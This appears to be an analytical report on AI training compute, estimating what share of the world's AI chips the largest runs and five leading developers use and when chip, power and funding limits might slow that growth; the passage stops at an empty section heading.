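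Growth rates multiply, so the last column compares their logarithms. By that measure, training time accounts for about a third of the fivefold annual growth. Removing that third leaves 5^(2/3), so the capacity that the largest runs occupied would have grown about 2.9-fold a year, close to the stock's 2.7-fold. The 90% interval of four to six becomes 2.5 to 3.3.

Other ways of removing the effect of duration give different answers. Multiplying the measured growth in chips by the growth in speed per chip gives 2.4-fold a year. Among the five largest models, the number of chips accounted for more of the growth, 48%, and a rough calculation gives 2.8-fold. Epoch AI separately measured duration for 38 leading language models released since 2020 and found that it grew 1.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Dividing fivefold annual growth by 1.4 gives 3.6-fold.

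Pilz and colleagues estimated the capacity that the largest runs required between 2019 and 2025 by dividing each run's training compute by its duration and by an assumed utilisation of 40%. They found that this capacity grew 3.4-fold a year. The leading company-owned AI supercomputers grew 3.0-fold a year over the same period, and the difference was not statistically significant. Throughout the period, those supercomputers had about ten times the performance the largest runs needed, so until 2025 the runs could grow without filling them. Grok-3, which seems to have used nearly all of Colossus for five months, was an exception.

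| Method | Growth in capacity occupied, per year |
|---|---|
| Chips × speed per chip, ten largest models | 2.4x |
| Chips × speed per chip, five largest models | 2.8x |
| Fivefold growth with a third removed | 2.9x |
| Pilz and colleagues | 3.4x |
| Fivefold growth divided by 1.4x longer training | 3.6x |

Small differences between these rates become large over several years. If occupied capacity grows 2.4-fold a year and the stock 2.7-fold, the occupancy share falls by more than a third in four years. If occupied capacity instead grows 3.6-fold a year, the share triples over the same period. The higher estimates are probably somewhat too high, because they leave out improvements in utilisation and the move to 8-bit training, both of which let a developer perform more FLOP with the same chips. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year, though only 22 models had usable figures.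 Adjusting for utilisation alone reduces the 3.6-fold estimate to about 3.2-fold.

The individual runs also leave it unclear whether the share has risen since GPT-4. The central estimate rises from 1.6% for GPT-4 to 2.6% for Grok 4, but the two ranges overlap between 1.7% and 2.9%. A rise since GPT-3 is more likely, because GPT-3's central estimate is 0.4% and the top of its range is well below the bottom of Grok 4's.

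The annual capacity share should be easier to interpret, since longer training counts towards it in full. It rose from about 0.02% for GPT-3 to 0.4% for GPT-4, far more than errors in the 2020 figures could explain, then roughly doubled to 0.8% for Grok-3. It did not keep rising. Grok 4 used hardly more compute than Grok-3 while the stock was growing about threefold a year, and the 2026 estimate is only 0.3%, or 0.6% if the run used 16-bit precision.

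This is far from the near-doubling every year that the growth rates imply. Growth of fivefold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would have produced a run of about 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, more than eight times Grok 4's compute and over three times the unconfirmed estimate. Either the largest runs have fallen behind the trend since early 2025, or the recent ones are missing from the public record.

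### The missing runs since Grok 4

Public information about the largest training runs has become scarcer. A September 2026 summary of Epoch AI's findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, more than a year after its release. None of the ten analyses that Epoch AI published between 16 September and 18 November 2026 estimates the compute used in a particular run. In May, Epoch AI said it had limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025. The fivefold growth rate is therefore based mainly on older models, even though the page that gives it was updated in November.

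Eight of the 33 models in Epoch AI's list have no figure for training compute, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One reason is that developers of closed models don't disclose it. Another is that estimating it from test scores no longer works for many new models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get some of their performance from the compute they use while answering. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to their training compute, and Epoch AI does not apply the method to them. Better training techniques cause a similar problem, because a newer model can reach the same score with less training compute.

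The list has an especially large gap for Google, which owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It has no estimate for Gemini 2.0 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google could have carried out a larger run than Grok 4's without appearing in the series. xAI may be prominent partly because Musk says a lot in public.

It's also possible that no training run has set a new record. Developers don't have to make each model larger than the last. Epoch AI believes OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's projections from earlier trends did imply about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and Grok-3 was the first in its data to pass that mark.

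If a run of 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP took place in mid-2026, it would have needed about 620,000 H100e for 100 days at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. That would be 2.5% of the stock at the time, about the same as Grok 4's share. In 16-bit arithmetic, the share would be 5%, higher than any central estimate in the table.

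## The view that compute is concentrating in a few developers

Developers have disclosed little about their largest runs since Grok 4, but there is better evidence of each developer's total compute. In 2025 the five largest developers' compute grew about fourfold, while the world's stock grew threefold, so their combined share rose. If each developer keeps using the same fraction of its chips for its largest run, that run will use a growing share of the world's compute too.

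### How much compute each developer uses

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (xAI's name since SpaceX bought it). Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range of plausible values, then recalculates the total many times with values drawn from those ranges. The median result is the central estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the interval.

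OpenAI is the best documented of the five because it published the electric power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added Nvidia's chip models in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them. An H100 and its supporting equipment draw about 1,450 watts. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but performs 2.5 times as many operations, so it provides about 1.8 times as much compute per watt. OpenAI's compute therefore roughly quadrupled each year while its power only tripled. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million for 2025.

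The figure for Anthropic depends on a less reliable source, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in making a competitor look small. Epoch AI allows a wide margin of error and assumes that about half of this power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which perform fewer operations per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. For SpaceXAI, Epoch AI mainly counts the chips in the two Colossus data centres, and the company's own statements about them leave less room for error.

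The shares in the next table are these estimates divided by the central estimates of the installed stock, 5.3 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 16 million at the end of 2025. Their ranges reflect only the uncertainty about the developer's compute.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2024 | H100e, end of 2025 (90% interval) | Share, end of 2024 | Share, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) | 7.3% | 10.9% (7.8–13.7%) |
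| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) | 7.9% | 9.9% (6.3–15.9%) |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) | 3.9% | 7.4% (5.3–10.7%) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) | 4.7% | 6.2% (3.8–10.2%) |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) | 3.8% | 3.8% (3.4–4.4%) |
| All five | 1,466,000 | 6,127,000 | 28% | 38% |

Epoch AI's documentation gives SpaceXAI 635,000 H100e instead of 615,000, which makes little difference. The shares depend more on whether a developer's total includes the compute that cloud companies use to run its models. Epoch AI includes this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, but leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models. Including those chips could increase OpenAI's total by as much as 25%, which would raise its share to 13.6% (arithmetic).

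In May 2026, before it published these models, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's running chips and that the five developers together probably had less than half. The 15% figure assumes that chips take two quarters to install, which would put the world's running stock at 12 million H100e. The five developers' September totals come to 51% of that stock, but slower installation would also leave Google and Meta with fewer running chips, lowering the combined share to about 47% (arithmetic). More than half of the world's AI compute therefore probably went elsewhere, including to cloud customers, smaller developers and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

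### How firm the rise is

OpenAI's share was 6.9% at the end of 2023, 7.3% a year later and 10.9% at the end of 2025 (calculated). It hardly changed in 2024 because OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold while the world's stock grew 3.5-fold. Nearly all of the increase came in 2025, and one year is too short to establish a trend. The 2023 share is also imprecise because OpenAI rounded its power to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts. The reported 0.2 gigawatts could mean 0.15 to 0.25, so the share could be from 5% to 9% even if the other figures are right.

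Epoch AI's alternative estimate, based on cloud spending, weakens the evidence further. It gives OpenAI 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024, about 30% more than the estimate based on power. By the spending method, OpenAI's share rose only from 9.5% to 10.3% in 2025 (arithmetic). Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly, whereas the spending method requires inferring the year-end spending rate from annual totals and assuming a price per chip. That preference is reasonable, but a finding that compute is concentrating shouldn't depend on the choice between two plausible methods.

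The estimates for Google and Meta are weak evidence about the trend because neither company publishes how much of its compute goes to its AI lab. Google had about 3.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025. Its chief financial officer said about half of its machine learning compute served the cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and also runs Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, with an interval of 32% to 67%. For 2024, Epoch AI had no such statement and assumed a similar fraction with a wider range. The rise in DeepMind's share therefore reflects Google's chip purchases, with almost no evidence about how Google divided the chips.

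The evidence for Meta is weaker still. The company's running chips made up about 11% of the world's stock in both years (arithmetic). Its lab's estimated share rose only because Epoch AI assumes that the lab's part of those chips grew from 45% to 52% and adds some rented capacity. An increase is plausible, because Meta hired heavily for the lab in 2025 and promised it a great deal of compute. But the estimated size of the increase is based partly on analysts' remarks on a podcast, and Epoch AI describes its estimate as "vibe-sy".

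The combined share of the three developers other than Google and Meta still rose from 15% to 22% in 2025 (arithmetic). Anthropic and OpenAI each contributed about half of that increase. This result may reflect some selection bias, because Epoch AI chose developers that were among the largest in 2025 and 2026. A list drawn up in 2023 might have included companies that later fell behind, and their declining shares would have offset some of the gains.

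### Using chips without owning them

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A ranking by ownership is therefore quite different from a ranking by use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first in ownership and estimates that all Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

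That increase doesn't show that AI developers were taking a larger share of compute. Amazon can buy a chip to rent to a bank, or Meta can buy one to select advertisements, and both purchases raise the ownership figure. Ownership can also stay the same while use becomes more concentrated, as happened with Colossus 1.

SpaceX owns Colossus 1, where xAI trained Grok-3. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the entire data centre, along with part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100e, which this report calculates was about 1.1% of the world's stock in mid-2026. The rental moved that share from SpaceXAI to Anthropic. It did not change the five developers' combined share or SpaceX's share of ownership.

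The rental also makes historical tables easy to misread. An Epoch AI table of record-setting data centres lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 beside dates in 2024 and 2025, when xAI was still using it. Counting the data centre as Anthropic's in those years would credit Anthropic with the chips that trained xAI's Grok-3.

Renting lets a developer expand faster than building does, but it also makes each developer's share of compute less stable. SpaceX has also agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips from October 2026, which will again reduce the capacity available to SpaceXAI. DeepMind likewise can't use the chips that Google rents to Anthropic, so Epoch AI leaves them out of DeepMind's total.

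### Spending in 2026

The best argument that compute is still concentrating is that spending on it at Anthropic and OpenAI is growing faster than the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The world's AI compute is growing by a factor of 2.5 to 2.6 a year.

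Revenue is paying for part of this growth. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. Neither company can cover its plans from profits, but Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the expansion.

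Some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Epoch AI calculated in May that this would mean roughly another fourfold increase in H100e. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100e and Anthropic 4.8 million, which works out to 18% and 12% of the projected stock of 39 million. Their combined share would have risen from 18% to 30% in one year.

But spending can grow faster than compute if chips become more expensive to rent:

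growth in spending = growth in compute × growth in price per H100e-hour

If OpenAI's spending triples while the stock grows 2.6-fold, its share rises only if the average price it pays goes up by less than 15% a year. For Anthropic, the limit is 54% (both arithmetic). New chips usually make each operation cheaper, but Epoch AI noted in May that hourly rental prices had risen by about 30% in 2026. Google's contract with SpaceX costs $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100e, or $4.50 per H100e-hour (arithmetic), compared with the roughly $1.95 that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024. Older long-term contracts limit the effect on the average price, but some of the new spending is clearly buying less compute per dollar than before.

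By a rough calculation, Anthropic would have 6 to 8% of the world's AI compute in the third quarter, compared with 7.4% at the end of 2025. Its third-quarter spending is equivalent to $40 billion a year. The Colossus rental costs $15 billion a year, which leaves $25 billion for everything else if the total includes the full rent. That $25 billion would rent 2.0 million H100e at $1.40 per H100e-hour, about what Epoch AI's figures imply for 2025, or 1.4 million at $2. Adding Colossus 1 would give Anthropic 1.7 to 2.3 million H100e, out of roughly 28 million running worldwide that quarter.

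This estimate leaves out the part of Colossus 2 that Anthropic rents, whose size is unknown, so the true share could be higher. Even so, the share may have barely changed despite a fourfold increase in spending. The forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts would be much stronger evidence of concentration if the companies confirmed them.

### Dean's forecast

xAI has done the largest known training runs, though it had only about 4% of the world's stock of AI compute. Grok-3 used 100,000 H100s, about half of the company's chips at the end of 2024. If OpenAI had used half of its chips for one run at the end of 2025, we calculate that the run would have taken 5.4% of the world's stock, twice the central estimate for Grok 4.

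In April 2025 Dean forecast the leading developer's share of the world's AI compute and the fraction of its chips it would use for training. He expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading developer's share to grow about 1.5-fold a year, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. He reasoned that rising revenue would lead cloud companies to build mainly for the top developers, which would crowd out smaller users. He assumed for illustration that OpenAI would stay in the lead.

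The AI 2027 scenario follows one company through five successive models, Agent-0 to Agent-4. The next table shows Dean's figure for the developer's share of the world's AI compute, multiplied by the fraction of the developer's chips that he allocates to training each model. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | Training period | World stock (million H100e) | Developer share | Fraction used for training | Share of world compute | H100e in training (million) |
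|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10 | 6% | 40% | 2.4% | 0.24 |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 18 | 9% | 40% | 3.6% | 0.65 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 38 | 14% | 36% | 5.0% | 1.9 |
| Agent-3 | Mar – Aug 2027 | 60 | 16% | 24% | 3.8% | 2.3 |
| Agent-4 | Aug – Dec 2027 | 80 | 18% | 20% | 3.6% | 2.9 |

The developer's share triples over the whole period, but the share of world compute used for training peaks at 5.0% and then falls. The largest run's share therefore does not keep rising, even in this scenario of strong concentration. Dean expects the company to move chips from training to running experiments and producing training data once AI systems do much of its research. The number of chips in training still grows twelvefold, because the world's stock grows eightfold.

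Dean is more confident in his forecasts of the stock and its distribution, which he calls "uncertain but informed", than in his division of a developer's compute, which he calls "a best guess". The products in the table combine the two. They also treat all training in each period as a single run. This is reasonable for Agent-2, but Dean expects no large pretraining runs in 2027, and Agent-3 and Agent-4 mostly add further training to the earlier model.

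Dean's forecast of developer shares had held up well by the end of 2025. He expected the leading developer to have 1.6 million H100e, or 9% of a total of 18 million, while Agent-1 was in training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million at the end of the year, or 10.9% of a slightly smaller total. OpenAI's share grew 1.5-fold in 2025, the rate Dean had forecast, after growing only about 6% in 2024. He was less accurate about Anthropic. His figure for the end of 2024 was 360,000 H100e, compared with Epoch AI's 209,000.

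There is no public evidence of the runs Dean forecast. Agent-0 would have used 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025, twice the estimate for Grok 4, which came out two months later. Agent-1 would have used 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026, three times the unconfirmed estimate for that period. The unconfirmed run's share of the stock was 1.2%, or 3.1% at the top of the range, compared with 3.6% in Dean's forecast. A larger run may have gone unreported, since OpenAI had enough chips for one. But OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, so training a model on 40% of its chips would have left only a fifth of its research compute for other work. Dean's training fraction is therefore the most doubtful part of his forecast.

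### How many developers could train at the same scale

If a run uses a share *s* of the world's chips, at most 1/*s* runs of that size can happen at once. At 2.5%, close to Grok 4's share, the limit is 40 runs.

The number of developers that could carry out such a run is far smaller, because most of the world's chips belong to pools that are too small or already have other uses. The next table shows how many of the five developers had enough chips for one run of each size at the end of 2025, calculated from Epoch AI's central estimates. The middle case assumes that a developer can spare half of its chips.

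| Run's share of the stock | H100e needed | Limit from the stock (1/*s*) | Developers able to use half their chips | Developers able to use all their chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 190,000 | 83 | 5 | 5 |
| 2.5% | 400,000 | 40 | 4 | 5 |
| 5% | 800,000 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 10% | 1,600,000 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

OpenAI is the single developer in the 5% row, and DeepMind falls short of the threshold by about 1%, well within the error of the estimates. Companies outside the five could add to the count. Microsoft and Amazon own enough chips for runs of this size, but they rent many of them out, and Epoch AI does not know how many they use for their own models. Chinese companies would have had to pool nearly all the chips they owned to reach 5%, although they also rent chips abroad. The table also assumes that a developer can use all of its chips together, even when they are in different data centres.

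Concentration can reduce the number of competing developers without making any single run larger. In the last row of Dean's forecast, a run uses 3.6% of the world's chips, so the world has enough chips for 27 runs of that size at once. The leading company has 18% of the chips, enough for five of those runs.

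## The view that the stock will limit how fast runs can grow

If the largest runs keep growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips, their share of the stock will eventually reach a limit, and later runs can then grow only as fast as the stock. On simple assumptions, the share could reach its limit between late 2029 and early 2032, but small changes in the growth rates move the date by years. Forecasters have predicted limits of this kind since 2018, and the first trend they studied ended well before it reached any of the predicted limits.

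### The time to the ceiling

Suppose the H100e in the largest run grow by a factor *g* each year and the installed stock by a factor *h*. The run's share then grows by a factor of *g/h* each year. If the share starts at *s* and cannot exceed *m*, it reaches the ceiling after *t* years, where s × (g/h)ᵗ = m. Solving for *t* gives:

t = ln(m/s) ÷ ln(g/h)

A share of 2%, typical of recent record runs, has to grow tenfold to reach a ceiling of 20%. If runs grow fivefold a year and the stock grows 3.3-fold, the share grows 1.5-fold a year and reaches the ceiling in about 5.5 years. If the stock grows only 2.5-fold, the share doubles every year and gets there in about 3.3 years. The 2.5-fold rate fits chip sales since 2024 better, because the 3.3-fold rate includes the surge of 2023.

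The 20% ceiling is a guess from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), which assumes that one laboratory can obtain at most about 20% of the chips produced. For electric power, the same analysis assumes that the largest company has 33% of AI data centre capacity and can use 80% of that for one run, which makes the ceiling 26%. The 80% is probably too high, because Epoch AI's later work on power demand estimated that training, experiments and inference each took roughly a third of the power used for AI. Using a third instead of 80% would lower the ceiling to 11%.

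The next table changes one input at a time (all figures are calculated).

| Inputs | Years to the ceiling |
|---|---|
| Base case: s = 2%, m = 20%, g = 5, h = 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Starting share of 1% | 4.3 |
| Starting share of 3% | 2.7 |
| Ceiling of 11% | 2.5 |
| Ceiling of 40% | 4.3 |
| Runs grow 4-fold a year | 4.9 |
| Runs grow 6-fold a year | 2.6 |
| Stock grows 3.3-fold a year | 5.5 |
| Stock grows 4-fold a year | 10.3 |
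| Runs grow 2.9-fold a year | 15.5 |
| Runs grow 2.4-fold a year | Never |

When the share doubles every year, a twofold error in the starting share or the ceiling moves the date by one year. Errors in the growth rates matter much more, especially when the rates are close together, because the formula divides by the difference between them, which is then near zero.

The last two rows use slower growth because part of the fivefold growth in training compute comes from longer runs, which don't need more chips. Even at 3.6-fold a year, the highest estimate of growth in occupied capacity, the share would take 6.3 years to reach 20%.

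Longer runs can only postpone the ceiling, however. Epoch AI judged in 2024 that training runs were unlikely to last more than a year, and would probably stay under six months while chips and methods kept improving quickly. Once runs stop getting longer, almost all further growth has to come from more or faster chips. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the stock 2.5-fold, each doubling of the run's length delays the ceiling by a year. Extending runs from 100 days to 200 would move the ceiling from 3.3 years away to 4.3, and extending them to a full year would move it to 5.2 (arithmetic). These estimates assume that fivefold growth continues, but the largest known runs have fallen behind that rate since early 2025.

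### Earlier predictions of a limit

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold a year. OpenAI expected cost to end this trend eventually but thought it could last several more years. The largest runs used hardware that cost less than $10 million, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". At tenfold growth a year and constant prices, those limits were five to six years away (our calculation). OpenAI also pointed out that companies used most of their AI compute for inference and could move chips from inference to training, so a run's share of the existing chips had room to rise.

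Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, made a forecast by applying the formula above to money instead of chips. He estimated that the largest run at the time, for DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million, and that the cost of record runs was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one run and the US government $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the share it had spent on the Manhattan Project. The trend would reach the private limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government's in 5 to 6. Much cheaper specialised chips might add another three or four years, so the trend had to end by about 2028.

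The trend ended much sooner than the dates Carey gave. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) argued that it had stopped at about the time OpenAI described it. GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas two more years at the old rate would have brought more than a hundredfold increase (arithmetic). Carey had presented his dates as upper bounds, and they held, but an upper bound is a poor guide to when a trend will end.

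In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) compared the same trend with the supply of chips. They estimated that 35 million AI chips entered data centres each year and that each lasted three years. If the trend continued, by December 2025 a single model would need all of those chips for three years. They also calculated that the cost of a run would exceed US GDP in June 2026, or in May 2027 if the compute a dollar could buy doubled every two years.

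Lohn and Musser's chip count was far too high. Data centres brought in 37% of Nvidia's revenue, and Lohn and Musser assumed that data centres also took 37% of its chips, though they acknowledged that data centre chips cost more than most others. This gave 28 million Nvidia chips a year, while Epoch AI later cited shipments of 2.64 million for 2022. The error had little effect on the date they forecast, because with growth of more than tenfold a year, a tenfold error in supply moves the date by about one year. If the share only doubles each year, the same error moves the date by 3.3 years, so today's forecasts depend much more on accurate chip counts.

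Lohn and Musser correctly expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already, and growth to slow rather than stop. Their trend line implies a run of about 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2025, which works out to roughly 900 times the estimate for Grok 4. Chip supply can't explain the gap, since Grok 4 used only about 2.6% of the world's stock.

Forecasts based on the slower growth that followed have been too low. *Projecting compute trends in Machine Learning* (2022) repeated Carey's calculation with compute doubling every six months, or growing fourfold a year. It estimated that growth at that rate could last another 8, 12 or 18 years, depending on how quickly computing became cheaper, and gave the 8-year case a weight of 75%. Its median projection for the largest run of 2025 was 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an upper bound of 1.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used more than three times the upper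 bound.

In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that the largest training runs could probably keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. A run would then use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and need almost 20 million H100e. If one laboratory could get 20% of the chips, manufacturers would have to supply about 100 million H100e. Epoch AI expected power to limit growth first, followed by chip production.

Chip production has been well above that requirement. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total sold will reach about 49 million H100e by the end of 2026. Even if quarterly sales stopped growing then, the total would pass 100 million in the first half of 2028 (arithmetic). Training runs have also kept up with fourfold annual growth. At that rate, a run one year after Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in mid-2024, would have used about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used three times that.

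### When the leading developers run out of room

The current version of the argument is about developers' share of the world's AI compute. In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI considered what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of that compute and quadrupled their amount every year while the world's total tripled. Their share would double in about 2.5 years and reach roughly 80% within five. At those rates they would have all of the world's AI compute in 5.6 years (calculated from the same figures), so their growth would have to slow before then. If the world's total grew 2.5-fold a year instead, their share would double in 1.5 years and reach 80% in three.

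You calls this a naive illustration and says there is too little evidence to draw stable trend lines. He adds that the room for growth would run out sooner if other leading developers were also growing quickly. The calculation applies to the largest run as long as that run uses a fixed fraction of its developer's chips.

Once a developer can't gain a larger share of the stock, it can keep quadrupling its compute only if the world's supply quadruples too. The spending this requires follows from a simple relation:

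growth in new compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

In 2025 the largest cloud companies spent about 70% more than the year before, and the computing power newly installed worldwide grew 2.7-fold. If their spending is representative, each dollar bought about 1.6 times as much compute as in 2024. You's long-run estimate is lower, at about 1.3. At these rates, fourfold growth would require spending to grow 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold every year.

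You takes $1 trillion as a plausible level of AI capital spending for 2027. At those rates, spending would reach $2.5 to 3.1 trillion in 2028 and $6 to 9 trillion in 2029. Since $1 trillion is almost 1% of the world's annual output, the 2029 figure would be roughly 6 to 9% of today's output. You concludes that spending could grow this fast only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

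### Can the supply of chips speed up?

The usual reply is that the stock's growth isn't fixed. If developers want more chips and can pay for them, manufacturers will make more, and the limit will rise. This happened in 2023, when the compute added each quarter grew about sixfold. Individual suppliers can still expand very fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the total computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, as the company shipped 65% more chips and shifted to faster models.

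But total sales growth has not sped up since 2024, even though demand has exceeded supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers hit usage limits and outages in April because the company lacked server capacity. In May Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Delays may partly explain why sales growth has not sped up. Laboratories often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, and the most recent very large US power stations took about five years to build. Orders placed in 2026 may therefore take several years to have their full effect on the stock.

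In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI identified two bottlenecks in chip production: advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, planned to more than double its packaging capacity in 2024 and then expand it by 60% a year through 2026. The memory maker SK Hynix expected demand for high-bandwidth memory to grow 60% a year, while one analyst firm forecast 45% growth in output. From figures like these, Epoch AI projected that the number of AI chips produced would grow by 30 to 100% a year.

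The number of chips has grown at a rate in the upper part of that range. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and each chip gets about 1.4 times faster, the number of chips grows about 1.8-fold. Manufacturers have therefore already responded to demand, and faster than the memory forecasts suggested they could. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, with the number of chips doubling every year, the stock would eventually grow only 2.8-fold a year. In the base case above, the runs would then reach the ceiling in 4.0 years instead of 3.3. For the stock to keep up with runs that grow fivefold a year, the number of chips would have to grow about 3.6-fold a year.

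The supply of silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, leaves more room for growth. Epoch AI estimated that the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would need only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that type of chip. If chip numbers grow 1.8-fold a year and wafer capacity grows 5 to 20% a year, AI chips would fill that capacity six to eight years after 2024, or sooner if each chip uses more silicon (arithmetic). TSMC has given one customer most of a production line before, when Apple took around 90% of its most advanced output in 2023. Epoch AI estimated that devoting all of TSMC's advanced capacity to AI chips could raise the compute available for training about tenfold. A tenfold larger stock would delay the ceiling by 3.3 years in the base case, but TSMC could make that switch only once.

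Power has also grown faster than Epoch AI expected. Its 2024 analysis projected that AI data centres in the United States would grow from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 in 2030, which implies about 8 in mid-2026. By then, the world's 25 million H100e probably drew about 25 gigawatts, if each used around 1,000 watts, which is between the figures for the H100 and Nvidia's newer GB200. That fits the "tens of gigawatts" in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If half of it was in the United States, as Epoch AI's projections have assumed, the country had about 12 gigawatts, about 50% more than the 2024 projection implied.

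That pace will be harder to sustain. Chips' efficiency improved about 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, so a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year needs almost twice as much power each year. Starting from 25 gigawatts in mid-2026, it would need 156 gigawatts by early 2029 (arithmetic). That is as much as the consultancy McKinsey projects for data centres in 2030, according to The Information. The supply of power may therefore make it difficult for the stock to keep growing even at its present rate beyond 2029.

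### Paying for the chips

Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle pay for much of the world's AI infrastructure, and until recently they could do so from the cash their businesses generated. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared their capital spending with their operating cash flow, the cash a business produces before any investment. According to The Decoder's summary, *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, spending was growing about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%, so on those trends spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

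Amazon came close to that point early in the year. Its operating cash flow for the 12 months to March rose 30% to $148.5 billion, but The Next Web (2026) reported that its free cash flow, what is left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion. The companies have begun to raise money from outside sources. Alphabet sold $85 billion of shares and Amazon sold bonds, and FactSet (2026) described a wider turn to debt, new shares and large leases.

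Profitable companies can borrow to spend more than their cash flow, but the sums would soon become very large. By July analysts expected about $730 billion of AI capital spending in 2026. If cash flow equaled spending at that level and both trends continued, two years later the companies would be spending $2.1 trillion a year and would have to raise $1.0 trillion of it from outside (arithmetic). Investment in computing infrastructure had already risen from 0.7% to 1.4% of US GDP by the first quarter of 2026.

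Sources disagree about how soon finance will become a constraint. The Information's account of a panel of cloud company executives described capital as the main bottleneck, ahead of chips, but those companies depend on raising money themselves. Epoch AI is more optimistic, based on Anthropic's case. Both views are compatible with the present rate of growth continuing for another year or two. But this borrowing would sustain only 70% growth in spending, which has recently coincided with chip sales growing around 2.5-fold a year. For the stock to grow fivefold a year, spending would have to roughly triple every year, even if compute per dollar kept improving at 2025's rate.

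Supply's response to demand therefore explains well why the stock has grown so quickly, but it is a weak reason to expect the stock to keep up with fivefold growth in the runs. A shortage of money would also slow the runs directly, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from the companies that would have to borrow. The formula treats the two growth rates as independent, so the date it gives is too early if slower growth in the stock also slows growth in the runs.

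### Slower growth, not a halt

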